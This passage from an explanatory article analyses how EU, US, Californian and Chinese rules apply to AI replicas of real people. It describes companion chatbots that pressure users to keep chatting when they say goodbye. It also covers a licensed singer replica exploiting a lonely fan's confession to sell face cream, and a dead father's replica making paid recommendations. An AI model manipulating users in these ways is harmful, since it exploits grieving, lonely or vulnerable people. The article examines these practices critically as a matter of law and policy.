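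Article 50 sets transparency rules, which apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. Developers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make an audio, image or video deepfake must "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Clark and Lewandowsky). Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that disclosure will reduce the influence of a fake confession by about half. It will do less to limit the influence of an authorised replica whose users already know what it is.

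Older consumer law may do more. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to mislead consumers or put them under undue influence, whether or not the harm is significant. One sign of undue influence is exploiting a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. Bereavement would seem to qualify, though the drafters can't have had chatbots that imitate the dead in mind.

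California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is "artificially generated and not human". Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

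Most of these duties concern what the user knows and how the operator handles a crisis. A companion chatbot that tries to prolong the conversation every time a user says goodbye could comply with all of them. To address this problem, an earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, but the legislature dropped that provision.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Companies would have to give users of emotional companions an easy way to leave and could not obstruct them. The draft would also forbid services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. That would prevent some cruel frauds, but it would also stop an 80-year-old widower from talking to a replica of his wife, even if he wanted to. The mourners who tried such replicas with Manning and colleagues mostly liked having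 the replica speak to them as the dead person, so a flat ban would deprive some people of something they value.

The US Federal Trade Commission relies mainly on its general power to act against deception. Its endorsement guides require endorsements to reflect the endorser's "honest opinions, findings, beliefs, or experience". Its impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bans impersonating businesses and government agencies. The commission proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals, which would make it far more useful against unauthorised replicas. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. The order didn't require the companies to change anything.

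### Rules for voters

Dozens of states require candidates to disclose AI-generated images, videos or voices that mimic other candidates, according to Huangpu's *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*. Minnesota and Texas have banned political deepfakes for a period before an election. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 that it needed no new rule because its existing ones prohibit "fraudulent misrepresentation".

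Pennsylvania had no such law in March 2026. Its lower house had unanimously passed a bill that would let candidates sue over deepfakes knowingly spread within 90 days of an election without disclosing the use of AI. The bill was waiting in a state Senate committee, whose chair was "hopeful" but wouldn't commit to a vote.

Like the NO FAKES bill, these laws would often not apply to a text-only imitation like DonBot, because they cover what voters see and hear. They also aren't designed for fakes that use a candidate's real words. Texas Republicans made an AI video of the Democrat James Talarico reading his own old posts on X. Every word was his, but he never read the posts aloud, and the video's makers chose which ones to include.

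Campaign chatbots that send texts fall under different rules. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in their first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may require something similar. Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company, thinks a disclaimer makes the practice "a lot better" but defeats the purpose of contacting voters. A disclaimer may hurt a campaign only slightly, though, since the Wisconsin chatbot got a typical response rate despite calling itself a virtual assistant.

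A human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. A disclosure is most useful when the AI takes over, because the voter might otherwise think that the candidate has answered.

### Three replicas under these rules

The table shows how the main rules apply to replicas. All are in force except NO FAKES, which is a bill and is described here in its May version.

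| Rule | Who can act on it | Covers text-only replicas? | Applies if the source person consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | Source person, heirs, record company | No | No |
| US endorsement rules | Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Regulators | Yes | Yes |
| EU unfair practices directive | Regulators, consumers | Yes | Yes |
| California companion law | Injured users | Yes | Yes |

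Suppose a singer signs a licence for a replica that chats with fans and sells a face cream. Because the licence mentions the cream, the NO FAKES bill would provide no further protection. The fans know they are talking to an AI. If the replica says, "I use it every night," a claim a language model could easily invent, the endorsement rules require that the singer really does. The law therefore deals reasonably well with lies about the cream.

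The law deals badly with pressure. The singer's replica might tell a lonely fan that she'd be so happy if he tried a face cream, and bring up his confession last week that nobody notices him. If he buys six jars, the replica has told him nothing false about the product, and the purchase is not significant harm under Article 5. A European regulator could call it undue influence, but would first have to find out about a private conversation. The singer might be appalled, but she gave up her claim by consenting to the replica, and no one else has both a strong legal claim and an incentive to complain. She could protect her fans by demanding transcripts and a right to switch the replica off, but she isn't obliged to.

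How well the law protects a politician from an unauthorised replica depends in practice on who made it, although her lack of consent seems to make this the easiest case. If the replica speaks in her cloned voice and invents a confession, the NO FAKES bill would let her sue, and many states' election laws would also apply. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind a fake Joe Biden robocall $6 million, but he was an American who could be identified and located. A lawsuit is little use against an anonymous operator abroad, and any remedy may come after the election.

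Almost none of these rules apply when a rival openly offers a text chatbot that imitates a politician and labels it as AI. Perhaps they shouldn't, since voters may learn something from a debate over the politician's record, and a politician who refuses to debate bears some responsibility for being imitated. Requiring the operator to publish the persona prompt and source material would help more than a label, because reporters could then check whether the operator had instructed the replica to lose arguments.

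A replica of a dead parent is the hardest case. A woman signs up for a replica of her late father, made from his voice messages. After the free trial, it begins to recommend a delivery company, as in the Cambridge researchers' scenario. If she inherited his rights, she is both the user and the person who can sue under the NO FAKES bill, so a consent rule might protect the user, which it usually doesn't. But the bill targets replicas that are made available to the public, and hers talks only to her. The May text also requires a living person's licence to describe the intended uses, but a licence granted by heirs after a death requires only a signed written agreement, so terms she accepted a week after the funeral might be enough.

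Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Grief isn't on that list, and buying a takeaway meal isn't the significant harm that the ban requires. The 2005 directive fits this case far better, because the company knows about the bereavement and is using it to sell food. The simplest remedy would be to ban paid recommendations in the voice of a dead relative, which several of the people who build such services could presumably accept.

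### What platforms enforce

Companies can act faster than legislatures, and their consent rules are sometimes stricter than the law. Delphi, for example, applies its identity check to typed replicas, which the NO FAKES definition leaves out, as well as to spoken ones. The check protects the person being copied from impostors, but it doesn't limit what an authorised replica does to its users.

Other platforms act against replicas only after they are published. Meta, for example, acted against its celebrity bots only when Reuters was about to report on them. In October 2024, an automatic alert for his daughter Jennifer's name led Drew Crecente to a Character.AI chatbot that used her name and photograph. A former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. The company deleted the chatbot for breaking its impersonation rules after the family complained. People who have no such alert and aren't famous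 enough to attract reporters may never learn that a replica of them exists.

The companies that supply the underlying models can also intervene. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi's account over a replica of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. A group supporting Phillips had commissioned the replica, but OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning. Later that year DonBot, a hostile replica that also used OpenAI's technology, was able to take part in a debate, which suggests that enforcement depended on who noticed a replica.

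Removal is also less effective against chatbots than against videos. Under the NO FAKES bill, a platform that took down one unauthorised replica would have to remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. This works for videos because the file is the same each time someone uploads it. But a chatbot generates new speech for each user, and its maker can bring it back by pasting the persona prompt into a new account. To catch these replicas, platforms would have to check new characters' names, pictures and voices against real people before publishing them.

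Delphi already does roughly that, but it also turns away anyone who wants to make an unauthorised replica for a good reason. Safer behaviour towards users seems feasible too, since the companion app Flourish let users say goodbye without pressure. Its competitors could presumably have built their apps the same way, but users would then have spent less time on them.
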